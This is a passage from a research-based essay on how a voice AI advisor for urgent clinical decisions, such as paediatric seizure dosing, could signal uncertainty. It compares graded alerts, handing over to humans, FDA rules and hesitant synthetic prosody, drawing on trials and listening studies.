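| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which the clinician may open or ignore | 54% |
| Red | Safety-critical issue | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing | 68% |

The colours helped distinguish treatment plans and diagnoses that were more likely to contain errors. For diagnosis, error rates fell from 46% for red to 21% for green. Error rates for the choice of tests did not clearly differ by colour. The reviewers agreed only modestly about what counted as an error, so the order of the colours is more reliable than the exact percentages. A third of the treatment plans rated green still contained an error.

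Penda's staff set the thresholds by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions, and found that usability depended heavily on them. They kept the red alert for missing vital signs. Early versions also showed red for gaps in the patient's history. These gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the clinics' practice too much, so the staff relaxed that rule. They also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert set off a check of unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert.

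An advisor that stays silent unless something is wrong may leave clinicians waiting. The first version had no green tick, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. A later version added the tick. A doctor using a voice advisor might similarly hesitate after hearing a dose if a warning sometimes followed it. The advisor could avoid this by always giving any warning before the dose, or by ending every answer with a short tone.

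Timing also mattered. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. The company also chose speed over the better judgement of slower reasoning models and got the average response under three seconds, though a spoken warning would have to arrive even sooner.

Penda tested the tool by giving it to about half its clinicians in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed a sample of the records. After a one-month trial period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded and co-wrote the study.

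Good warnings alone were not enough. At the start, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering alerts, and the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%.

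Those last figures complicate the argument for few warnings, because the tool graded its warnings and reduced errors even though it showed red in more than a third of visits. The clinicians also had time to respond. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, and a clinician can spare three extra minutes more easily in a clinic than during a seizure.

### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

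Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial showed no clear effect. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which matches the adjusted odds rather than the raw counts.

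The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and one of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The records did improve. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

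The same panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged whether clinicians were right to resist them, which most override studies don't do. The panel considered 91.8% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% in full, 57.3% in part and 23.2% not at all. In 71.6% of cases, the panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was not justified. More than three-quarters of the alerts had some effect, which looks much better than the results for drug-interaction alerts, although the studies count responses differently. But even when a warning is serious, specific and usually right, clinicians often follow it only in part.

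The trial used GPT-4o, an older model, and Agweyu and colleagues describe its performance as a benchmark for its time. A current model would probably judge better what deserves a red alert, but that wouldn't necessarily make clinicians more willing to act on one.

In at least one case, the middle grade also gave a useful warning that an advisor limited to red alerts would not have given. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow prompt pointed out his raised heart rate, and when Njeri listened to his chest, she heard the sign of a heart defect that a specialist later confirmed. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time.

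### Warnings that people already hear in grades

Aviation has used graded spoken warnings for decades. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which gives two levels of warning. "Traffic, traffic" means that another aircraft may become a threat, so the pilots look for it and get ready to act, but don't change course on that warning alone. If the danger grows, the system says something like "Climb, climb", and the pilots must obey at once, even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. When the danger has passed, it says "Clear of conflict". Near the ground, where pilots have little room to manoeuvre, the system doesn't tell them to climb or descend.

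Each level has its own words and its own required response. Pilots don't have to work out what to do about a 70% chance of collision, and "traffic" and "climb" are hard to confuse even in a noisy cockpit. For the seizure, a mild warning might be "Check the weight" before the dose, which adds 1.2 seconds. A strong one might be "Stop. Weight: one-eight or eight-zero?", which takes 2.8 seconds and leaves the doctor with no dose to act on until someone answers.

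But TCAS has a big advantage over a medical advisor. It can directly measure how fast two aircraft are closing, using the signals they exchange. An advisor has no comparable measure of how close its answer is to being wrong, and warnings graded on a poor estimate would seem more precise than they are.

Clinical teams also learn graded warnings. TeamSTEPPS, an American government programme that trains them in communication, teaches staff to say "I am concerned", then "I am uncomfortable", then "This is a safety issue". A nurse who gets no response to the first phrase moves on to the next, and everyone on the team learns that the last one means stop. The choice of phrase depends on the listener's response as well as on the danger. Similarly, if an advisor said "Check the weight" and the doctor simply repeated "three thousand milligrams", it could move to the stronger warning.

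Working up through the graded warnings takes time, so the advisor should start with the strongest one when there is serious doubt about a dose that someone is already drawing up. Borrowing the exact phrases nurses use is also risky, because if an advisor often says "This is a safety issue" when nothing is wrong, staff may start to take the phrase less seriously when a nurse says it.

### Asking for advice and getting interrupted

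Clinicians don't ask for pop-up alerts, and the junior doctors in the Australian study were especially quick to close those that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. A clinician who asks a voice advisor a question wants to hear the answer, so a hedge that comes with it is more likely to get attention.

Ignoring a hedge also differs from dismissing a pop-up. A doctor who dismisses a pop-up about their decision is backing their own judgement, which may be sound, while one who ignores a hedge is trusting the advisor's answer more than its wording supports. They have little basis for that extra trust if they asked because they didn't know the dose. But if the hedge is about the child's weight, they may know that the child weighs 18 kg and that the advisor stated the right dose. Override rates for pop-ups therefore can't be used to predict how often ignoring a hedge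 would lead to overreliance, which needs separate experiments.

Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue that researchers should treat decision-support alerts separately even from bedside monitor alarms, because the two come from different sources and call for different responses. Researchers should be just as careful about grouping spoken hedges with either one.

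In 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice from an earlier version of AI Consult. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that they did so in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, with use rising from 4% to 47% over eight months. It also warns that overconfident clinicians may not use a tool that waits for a request. A voice advisor that waited to be asked would have the same problem, since a doctor who is sure of the wrong dose would not ask and so would not hear the warning.

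Clinicians who asked for advice didn't always act on it either. Agweyu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice on managing the patient agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Some of those notes may have needed no change, so the 62% isn't an override rate. But Korom and colleagues say that Penda found many cases in which clinicians didn't act on correct, usable feedback from this version. Clinicians might make little use of hedges too.

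Repetition could also make a hedge less effective, whether or not the doctor asked the question. The Australian doctors became desensitised because the same alerts kept coming back, as a fixed phrase such as "Check the weight" would. Hedges would be much rarer than alerts, though. One study that Khan and Schnipper cite found that critical care patients generate about 100 alerts a day. A doctor who asks a voice advisor 20 questions in a shift would hear four or five hedges at the low threshold in the example above, and about one at the high threshold.

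On average, one of those 20 answers would be wrong. The low threshold would flag it four times out of five but would also prompt about four needless checks. The high threshold would flag it three times out of five, with hardly any needless checks. Four needless questions about a weight are a minor nuisance over a whole shift, so the low threshold looks like the better choice in that case. The argument for fewer warnings is much stronger if all 20 answers come during one resuscitation, or if each check means phoning someone.

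## The case for answering plainly or handing over to a human

"Check the weight" is a useful warning because a doctor treating a seizure can act on it in three seconds. Other doubts give the doctor nothing quick to do. Suppose the advisor says "Probably one thousand and eighty milligrams" because it doesn't know which protocol the hospital follows. The doctor asked because they didn't know the dose, and they still have to choose one, now with an added worry. On this view, the advisor should either give a plain answer or hand the question over to a human, such as a senior doctor, a pharmacist or someone at a poison centre.

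### When an AI withholds its answer

Engineers call part of this policy selective prediction. The system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built such a system for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. A model gave each photograph a score from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal. The system accepted the model's answer when the score was clearly high or low, and deferred to a person when it fell in between. The researchers estimated that deferring about 1% of photographs would reduce the time people spent on the work from 302 hours to at most three.

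Estimates like this usually assume that people judge a deferred case as well as they would without the AI. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption on 198 online participants, who each judged 80 photographs that the model had deferred. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when they saw only a note that the model had deferred, perhaps because the note made them expect a hard photograph and look more carefully.

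Adding the model's guess made people less accurate. When participants saw both the guess and the note, which resembles a hedged answer, they were right about 59% of the time. The guess did the most harm when it was wrong and appeared without the note. People were then right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% on the same photographs in the other conditions. These results support withholding a doubtful answer altogether, although the differences are mostly small and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in every task.

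Clinicians responded less well in a newer study. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians treated three patients alone and then six with an AI model that scored the likelihood of each condition. For about half of the clinicians, the model hid its wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions on which the model would withhold its prediction.

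| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding a wrong prediction was better than showing it, mainly because it prevented unnecessary treatment. But clinicians whose prediction was withheld missed needed treatments as often as colleagues who saw the wrong prediction. They had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction wasn't evidence for or against the condition, yet some may still have taken it as a "no". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions the model scored may have come to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before were hardly affected, but they also differed from the others in age and training.

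These results come from a nearly ideal system. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, whereas a real advisor would let some through. Speech could also make the missed treatments worse. On a screen, the deferral message appears where the prediction would have been. If a spoken answer covers pneumonia and heart failure but leaves out lung disease, nothing alerts the listener to the omission. The advisor should therefore say what it left out. Saying "I haven't assessed lung disease" takes two seconds.

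In both experiments, the system handed the question back to the person already dealing with it, who could work out an answer from the photograph or the patient's notes. A doctor who has forgotten a dose can't work it out, so "I defer to you" would help no more than a hedge. The advisor has to bring in somebody else, which makes the patient wait.

### How sure the advisor needs to be

Whether a human is worth waiting for depends on how good they are and how long they take. Let *p* now be the chance that the advisor is right, *h* the chance that the human is right, *W* the harm from the clinician following wrong advice, and *D* the harm from waiting.

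If the advisor answers, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it hands over, the human may also be wrong, so the expected harm is (1 − *h*) × *W* + *D*. Answering is better when

(1 − *p*) × *W* < (1 − *h*) × *W* + *D*

Dividing by *W* and rearranging gives

*p* > *h* − *D*/*W*

Suppose, for illustration, that the human is right 95% of the time and each minute of waiting does 2% as much harm as wrong advice.

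| Wait for the human | *D*/*W* | Answer if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 5 minutes | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 20 minutes | 0.40 | 0.55 |

An advisor that is 75% sure should hand over to a pharmacist who is five minutes away, but answer if the only human is 20 minutes away. Urgency also lowers the confidence needed to answer, because each minute of waiting does more harm. A more dangerous drug raises this threshold. If a wrong dose of phenytoin did twice as much harm as a wrong dose of levetiracetam, and waiting did the same harm with either drug, the threshold for a five-minute wait would rise from 85% to 90%.

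The formula assumes that the clinician follows whatever they hear. If they would catch half of the advisor's wrong answers before acting, the five-minute threshold falls to 0.70. The formula also treats a mistake by the human as equally bad as the same mistake by the advisor, and leaves out any harm to the patient a senior doctor steps away from to take the call. Finally, it assumes that the advisor has an accurate estimate of *p*, which is a separate problem.

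The human's average accuracy can also be a misleading value for *h*, because cases that are hard for models tend to be hard for people too. In the wildlife study, participants who didn't see the model's guess were right 66.3% of the time on photographs that the model got right, and 50.5% on those it got wrong. If a pharmacist who is normally right 95% of the time is right only 80% of the time on questions that are hard for the advisor, the five-minute threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.70, and an advisor that used the 95% figure would hand over too often.

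The best person to ask about a misheard weight is the doctor who said it. Suppose the doctor will state the weight correctly 99% of the time and repeating it takes three seconds. At 2% a minute, *D*/*W* is 0.001, so the advisor should ask whenever it is less than about 99% sure of the weight. If the recogniser gives "eighteen" a 70% probability, that is far below the threshold. Once the doctor has confirmed the number, an advisor that is 98% sure of the rest of its answer passes every threshold in the table, so a short question can avoid many handovers.

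The 20-minute threshold shows a weakness in answering plainly. An advisor that was 56% sure would state a dose that is nearly as likely to be wrong as right, and a doctor would probably rely on it as much as if the advisor were 99% sure. The formula shows only that waiting would be worse, which is no reason to hide the doubt from a doctor who might have time to open the guideline.

### Answering while calling

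The advisor can also answer immediately while calling a human. Saying "One thousand and eighty milligrams. Calling pharmacy" takes only 0.8 seconds longer than saying the dose alone, and the doctor also learns that nobody has confirmed the dose yet but someone is about to.

This works best when the team can stop or correct the treatment. Levetiracetam goes in over five minutes, so a child wrongly given 3,000 mg because of the misheard weight would reach the correct total of 1,080 mg after 108 seconds. A pharmacist who caught the mistake by then could prevent the overdose, and one who caught it after three minutes could prevent part of it. With a drug that a nurse injects in a few seconds, the call would almost always come too late. An underdose is easier to correct because the team can give the rest.

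If an advisor is 75% sure and a pharmacist is one minute away, the expected harm is 25% of *W* when the advisor answers alone. Waiting for the pharmacist lowers it to 7% of *W*, with 5% from the pharmacist's own errors and 2% from the delay. If the team starts treatment on the advisor's answer and the pharmacist's answer arrives in time to replace it, the expected harm is about 5% of *W*. Starting a slow infusion at once may therefore be better than even a short wait.

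The pharmacist should work out the dose before hearing the advisor's figure. Participants in the wildlife study followed the model's guess most when they were least sure of themselves, and a pharmacist who has just picked up the phone might do the same. Asking "What dose for eighteen kilos?" gets an independent check, whereas asking "Is three thousand milligrams right?" encourages the pharmacist to agree.

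### What a good handover needs

A handover helps only if somebody picks up. The advisor needs a current list of who is on call, and hospitals could record how long each service takes to respond so that the advisor can estimate the wait realistically. It should tell the doctor that estimate, for example "Pharmacist, about two minutes", so the doctor can decide whether to carry on without one. If the call goes unanswered, the expected wait grows and the threshold for answering falls, so the advisor may have to answer even if it was right to hand over at first.

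The person who picks up also needs the facts in an order they can follow. Many hospitals teach staff to give the situation, background, assessment and recommendation, or SBAR. For the child in the running example, whose weight the doctor has now confirmed, the summary might be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Situation | "A child in resus has been convulsing for fifteen minutes." |
| Background | "Two doses of benzodiazepine have failed. Confirmed weight eighteen kilos." |
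| Assessment | "Levetiracetam is next, but protocols disagree on the dose." |
| Recommendation | "Please give the dose for this hospital." |

That summary is 36 words, or just over 14 seconds of speech. The advisor could prepare it while the phone rings, which would help because people summarise badly under stress. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated cardiac emergency in which stressed paramedics still carried out well-practised checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case.

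The summary can contain mistakes. The stroke system described earlier recorded a blood thinner that nobody had mentioned, and a pharmacist who received such an error in a tidy summary would have little reason to question it. If the advisor reads the summary aloud, the team can correct it, but everyone has to listen for 14 seconds. Sending it silently saves that time but removes the check. A reasonable compromise is to read aloud only the facts that determine the dose, such as the patient's weight and the drugs already given.

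The crews Bai and colleagues interviewed saw drawbacks in phoning a remote doctor, but ambulance staff also have reservations about AI. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians across the United States, who feared that AI would disrupt the shared awareness a crew depends on. Their concerns included unreliable technology, insensitivity to the situation, and loss of professional autonomy. An advisor that speaks into one paramedic's earpiece would disrupt that awareness further, since a colleague drawing up the drug wouldn't hear the dose or know that a doctor was coming to the phone. A loudspeaker would let the whole crew hear, but it would reduce the patient's privacy.

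Some companies already automate handovers in phone calls with patients. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, describe the system that their company, Hippocratic AI, uses. More than 30 specialised models supervise the one that talks. Some of them determine when a high-risk case should go to a human, and another part of the system can transfer the call. In the company's audits of real calls, the talking model alone made escalation errors 7.4% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the full system.

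This is a vendor's account of its own product, and a single error rate doesn't separate missed handovers from needless ones. The design still makes sense, because a model that keeps producing fluent answers beyond its competence can't be relied on to detect when it should stop. But the system misrecognised medical speech 7.3% of the time with or without the supervisors. A patient on a routine call can also wait for a nurse more easily than a doctor treating a seizure can wait for advice.

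### Only what a doctor has signed

Peter Antevy, a paediatric emergency doctor who directs ambulance services in Florida, argues that chatbots should not generate urgent clinical advice for paramedics at all. In Handtevy's *The Case Against an AI Chatbot in EMS* (emergency medical services), he imagines a paramedic in a moving ambulance asking aloud for a ketamine dose for a five-year-old with a broken thigh bone. The answer may be correct, but the doctor responsible for the service has never approved its wording.

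Antevy sees this as a legal problem as well as a clinical one. A hospital doctor uses reference works and their own judgement, but a protocol defines what an American paramedic may do. In 21 states, the state's medical director signs the protocol and it has the force of law. A paramedic who follows it acts within their licence. Antevy calls a chatbot's version of the protocol "a paraphrase masquerading as policy", and asks who would answer for it in court when the vendor disclaims responsibility and the medical director never saw it.

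He also argues that a direct answer lets the paramedic skip the steps that make a dose safe. A protocol takes the paramedic through assessment, contraindications and alternatives before the dose. Ketamine may appear in separate protocols for pain, agitation and anaesthesia, with a different dose in each, so "What is the ketamine dose?" has no single answer. A hedge wouldn't help here, but the advisor could take two seconds to ask "For pain or for sedation?"

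The usual proposed fix is to have the model look up the relevant passage in the agency's own protocol before answering. Antevy says this reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them, and he cites a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid them entirely. The model may still confidently misread a section or blend two similar ones. He argues that "usually right" isn't good enough in paediatric dosing.

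That standard is too strict if it applies only to the machine. The remote doctor is sometimes wrong too, and a child in pain or having a seizure may be harmed by the wait. Proof that the machine will always make some errors doesn't show that it will make more than a tired paramedic working from memory. A system that can decline to answer also doesn't have to invent something. Antevy's legal argument is harder to rebut, because it would apply even to a very accurate chatbot. It is weaker in the seizure example, where a hospital doctor is asking.

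Antevy allows an exception for software that finds the signed protocol and shows it to the clinician unchanged. A voice advisor could similarly use the language model only to find the passage, then read the approved words aloud and leave the arithmetic to a calculator. It could still choose the wrong passage or mishear the patient's weight. Reading a whole protocol aloud would also take too long (300 words take two minutes), so a medical director would have to approve a short spoken version.

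He prefers an interface that reaches the right page in two taps. Handtevy, the company he founded, sells protocol software to nearly 3,000 ambulance services and hospitals, and the article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Two taps may well be quicker than typing a question and reading a paragraph, but tapping is harder than speaking for a paramedic with blood on their gloves.

Antevy's strongest demand is for trials. He points to one in Copenhagen, where a machine-learning model monitored more than 169,000 emergency calls for cardiac arrests. It recognised 85% of them, against 77.5% for the dispatchers, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did no better than those who didn't. The dispatchers hadn't asked for the alerts, so the result may not apply to answers a clinician requests. But it does show that a plain and usually correct message can fail to change what people do.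 Antevy cites no trial of Handtevy's own product.

### How the FDA treats urgent decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also treats urgent advice as a special case. American law excludes decision-support software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA guidance now in force, issued on 29 January, says that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" doesn't meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

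The FDA's reasoning rests on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The agency says this bias increases when people must act urgently, because they can't consider other information. Urgency lowers how confident the advisor must be for answering to be better than waiting, but it also makes the clinician less likely to catch a wrong answer.

The FDA's examples show how much timing matters. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary clinical data, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts that risk over the next 24 hours. It makes the same distinction between advice on chronic back pain and advice on back pain after an injury that may need immediate treatment. An earlier version of the guidance also counted urgency under the third criterion, which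 concerns the type of recommendation. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency removed urgency from the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth.

An advisor that its maker intends for dosing during a seizure would therefore probably count as a device. Adding a hedge or a link to the guideline wouldn't change that, because the doctor would still have no time to review anything. The same product's answers to a doctor on the way to work might be exempt, because the FDA can assess a product's functions separately. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law. It also recommends that software flag missing or unexpected input, which for a voice advisor would include a doubtful value for the patient's weight.

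Those rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is neither draft nor final guidance. According to DHInsights, one idea is an exam in which an AI tool would have to recognise safety problems and escalate them to humans. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA also asks whether to judge a device against the care a patient would otherwise get, such as delayed review by a specialist or no intervention. The threshold formula makes the same comparison, which would favour an imperfect advisor more in an ambulance than in a hospital with a pharmacist nearby. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. MedTech Dive noted after the discussion paper came out that no medical device on the market yet used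 generative AI in a regulated way.

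## The case for letting the voice sound unsure

Confidence labels, warnings and phone calls all take time or need another person. A colleague who half-remembers a dose also signals doubt more quickly, often without meaning to, by pausing before the number, saying "um", slowing down or letting their pitch rise at the end as if asking a question. Prosody is the pitch, speed, loudness and pauses of speech. On this view, the advisor should use prosody as people do, so that a doubtful answer sounds doubtful and needs few extra words.

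The idea comes from research on how people answer questions. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, found that listeners use prosody and filled pauses (such as "uh" and "um") to judge how well a speaker knows the answer. In-Mind's *When conversations flow* summarises the finding by saying that a speaker who replies instantly seems knowledgeable, but an "um" or a moment's silence can destroy that impression.

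### What doubt sounds like

In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) identified the cues by using a computer to randomly alter the pitch, loudness and speed of made-up words, rather than asking actors to sound unsure. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs and chose the more certain-sounding version in each. Words sounded doubtful when the pitch rose towards the end, the syllables began softly and the speech was slow. Average pitch made no clear difference.

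Listeners seem to pick up these cues without much thought. When Goupil and colleagues asked people how a speaker who is certain sounds, their answers differed on most of the cues, including whether the pitch rises or falls, even though their earlier ratings had followed the same pattern. In a memory test that didn't mention tone of voice, 40 people remembered made-up words slightly better when the speaker sounded doubtful or dishonest. A doctor with little attention to spare might therefore notice a doubtful tone. But the tone could also make a number easier to remember, which would do harm if the number were wrong and the doctor missed the doubt.

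Human voices are not a very good guide to how certain the speaker feels. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, had 20 people complete sentences aloud by choosing between words, some of them obscure, and rate their own certainty. Five listeners then rated how certain each of the 600 sentences sounded. The correlation between the speakers' and listeners' ratings was 0.42. Speakers sounded more certain than they felt by over one point on a five-point scale in 41% of cases, and less certain by that much in 8%. Some sounded like radio broadcasters however they felt, while others always sounded meek. A synthetic voice that followed a fixed rule could be more consistent.

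Prosody can also show which part of a sentence is in doubt. Pon-Barry and Shieber's software correctly identified which of two phrases had made a speaker unsure in more than 90% of cases. An advisor that said "for, uh, eighteen kilos" would signal doubt about the weight specifically, while a "probably" at the start of the answer wouldn't show which part was in doubt. Nobody has shown that a busy listener can locate the doubt as well as the software did.

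### Experiments with synthetic voices

In *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) tested how "uh", speed and pitch affect how confident a synthetic voice sounds. They synthesised eight sentences beginning "I think", each with no "uh", an "uh" at the start or an "uh" in the middle, at three speeds and three pitches. Thirty-five people rated the resulting 216 recordings from "very hesitant" to "very confident". The "uh" had by far the largest effect, especially in the middle of the sentence. The recordings rated most confident were fast and low-pitched with no "uh", and those rated least confident were slow and high-pitched with an "uh" in the middle.

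Pitch mattered in this study, although average pitch made no difference to Goupil and colleagues' listeners. The synthesiser may explain the difference. The researchers set only the average pitch of each stretch of speech, and the synthesiser may sometimes have raised that average by ending the sentence on a rise. A developer would do better to control the final rise directly.

In *On the role of disfluent speech for uncertainty in articulatory speech synthesis* (Bellinghausen, Fangmeier and colleagues, 2019), a robot identified fruit and vegetables in pictures. It answered after one second or four, with or without the German "äh", and with falling or rising pitch. The longer pause, the "äh" and the rising pitch each made the robot sound less certain to the 36 students who listened. All three together had a stronger effect than any single cue, but adding the long pause to an "äh" made no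 clear difference. An earlier study of 261 students by members of the same team also found that the effects of the cues broadly add up.

Székely, Mendelson and Gustafson (2017), in *Synthesising Uncertainty*, found that a softer voice, filled pauses and drawn-out function words (such as "the" and "of") all made a synthetic speaker sound less sure, but that some of these cues changed one another's effects. A developer who wants a voice to sound slightly unsure therefore has to test the whole combination of cues on listeners.

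Sounding unsure also takes time. Carlson, Gustafson and Strangert (2006), in *Cues for hesitation in speech synthesis*, note that speech sounds hesitant because of the total time added, whether by pausing or by stretching a word. Slowing from the medium to the slow speed in Kirkland and colleagues' recordings would add about 0.4 seconds to the 3.6-second levetiracetam answer. The robot's "äh" also lasted 0.4 seconds, about as long as it takes to say "probably". Only the rise in pitch adds no time. Prosody therefore saves little time over a one-word hedge, but a good deal over naming the reason for doubt.

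### Do people hear doubt in a machine?

*Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025) suggests that people respond to these cues even in a voice they know is artificial. Forty native Mandarin speakers rated 320 recordings of factual statements in confident and doubtful tones, half by human speakers and half by AI copies of the same voices. Recordings that sounded more confident also seemed more trustworthy, and the link was about equally strong for human and AI voices. The same people gave both ratings, so part of the link may reflect a general liking for some recordings. The study didn't test whether anybody would act on the statements.

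AI voices may convey subtle tones less clearly than human voices. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling* (Fan and Liu, 2025), listeners identified the emotion in 73% of AI recordings and 80% of human ones, with larger gaps for fear and sadness than for anger and happiness. Doubt also depends on small changes in pitch and timing, though the study didn't test it.

People also expect machines to be confident. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, showed 113 people a series of choices between two images, described as made by either a person or a robot. The two performed identically, but the observers put the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. Slow responses lowered the estimates for both, and slightly more for the robot. The experiment didn't involve speech, but it suggests that an AI voice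 may need stronger signs of doubt than a human voice to seem equally unsure.

### Passing confidence to the synthesiser

Synthetic voices are usually fluent by default. Dall, Tomalin and Wester (2016), in *Synthesising Filled Pauses*, observed that speech synthesisers of the time rarely modelled sounds such as "um" and couldn't produce them convincingly. Newer systems can, but a developer who chooses a voice because it sounds pleasant and fluent still gets one that sounds equally sure of everything. Goupil and colleagues point out that even a neutral tone can sound certain. For example, Google's co-clinician, a medical system, stayed articulate while leaving out necessary questions.

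In a chained design, the language model passes only text to the synthesiser, so any estimate of confidence is lost unless the developer sends it separately. Kirkland and colleagues' synthesiser shows how this could work. They trained it on unscripted monologues by one Irish speaker and labelled each stretch of speech with its average pitch and speed, on a scale where −1 and 1 were close to the speaker's own extremes. To produce a new sentence, they typed the text, put "uh" where they wanted it and entered numbers for pitch and speed.

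An advisor could derive those settings from its confidence in each part of the answer. The levels in this table are only examples.

| Confidence in the item | Delivery | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | Normal speed, falling pitch | None |
| 85–95% | Slower, with a rise on the doubtful item | 0.4 seconds |
| 75–85% | The same, with "uh" before the item | 0.8 seconds |
| Below 75% | Ask a question or hand over | Depends on the reply |

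The researchers chose the cues in all these experiments, so none tested a voice whose hesitations followed a real system's confidence. A speech-to-speech model would be harder to control because it has no separate synthesiser to receive a confidence score. The developer would have to train the model to vary its delivery, then check whether the audio did vary.

The training recordings can also introduce false doubt. *How to train your fillers*, by Székely, Henter and colleagues, explains that if nobody labels each "uh" and "um" in recordings of spontaneous speech, the synthesiser may insert them into fluent text. A random "uh" before a correct dose would wrongly signal doubt to the clinician.

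### What the doctor might hear instead

A hesitant speaker can sound incompetent as well as unsure. In *Pardon my disfluency*, Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely (2023) played 20 people synthetic lectures and outdoor instructions, each lasting 30 to 40 seconds. Speakers who repeated more words seemed less confident and less competent. Adding "um" also made listeners less willing to rely on the speaker to teach them something. Less reliance is appropriate when an answer is doubtful, but a doctor who hears several hesitations may conclude that the whole system is poor and stop listening to its good answers.

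Giving a reason can soften that judgement. In a second experiment, with 32 people, half heard the speaker apologise for being anxious. Without the apology, competence ratings fell from 5.7 out of 7 for fluent speech to 3.4 for the version with the most disruptive repetitions. With the apology, they fell only from 5.1 to 4.8, which was not a clear difference. An advisor shouldn't claim to be anxious, but it could give its real reason, such as "I may have misheard the weight", and sounding hesitant would then add little.

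Doctors may also differ in whether they hear doubt in a voice. Goupil and colleagues found that English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French rated the altered French recordings much as French speakers did, which is good evidence that the cues work across some languages. But they did not test a sizeable group who speak a tonal language, in which pitch distinguishes words, or a dialect in which ordinary statements often end on a rising pitch. The Mandarin study shows that a doubtful tone can work in a tonal language, but its listeners were hearing their own language. In a follow-up with French listeners, three of the 20 who rated certainty didn't reliably tell the confident recordings from the doubtful ones. Bellinghausen and colleagues cite research in which adults with Asperger syndrome relied less on intonation than other listeners did.

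A noisy room makes these differences worse. One sign of doubt is a soft start to each syllable, which an alarm or hearing loss can easily hide, and softening the voice may also make the dose harder to hear. Slow speech is ambiguous too. A nurse may read out a critical number slowly so that everyone catches it, which is good practice and unrelated to doubt. If the advisor did the same, a clinician could mistake its most carefully checked number for a guess.

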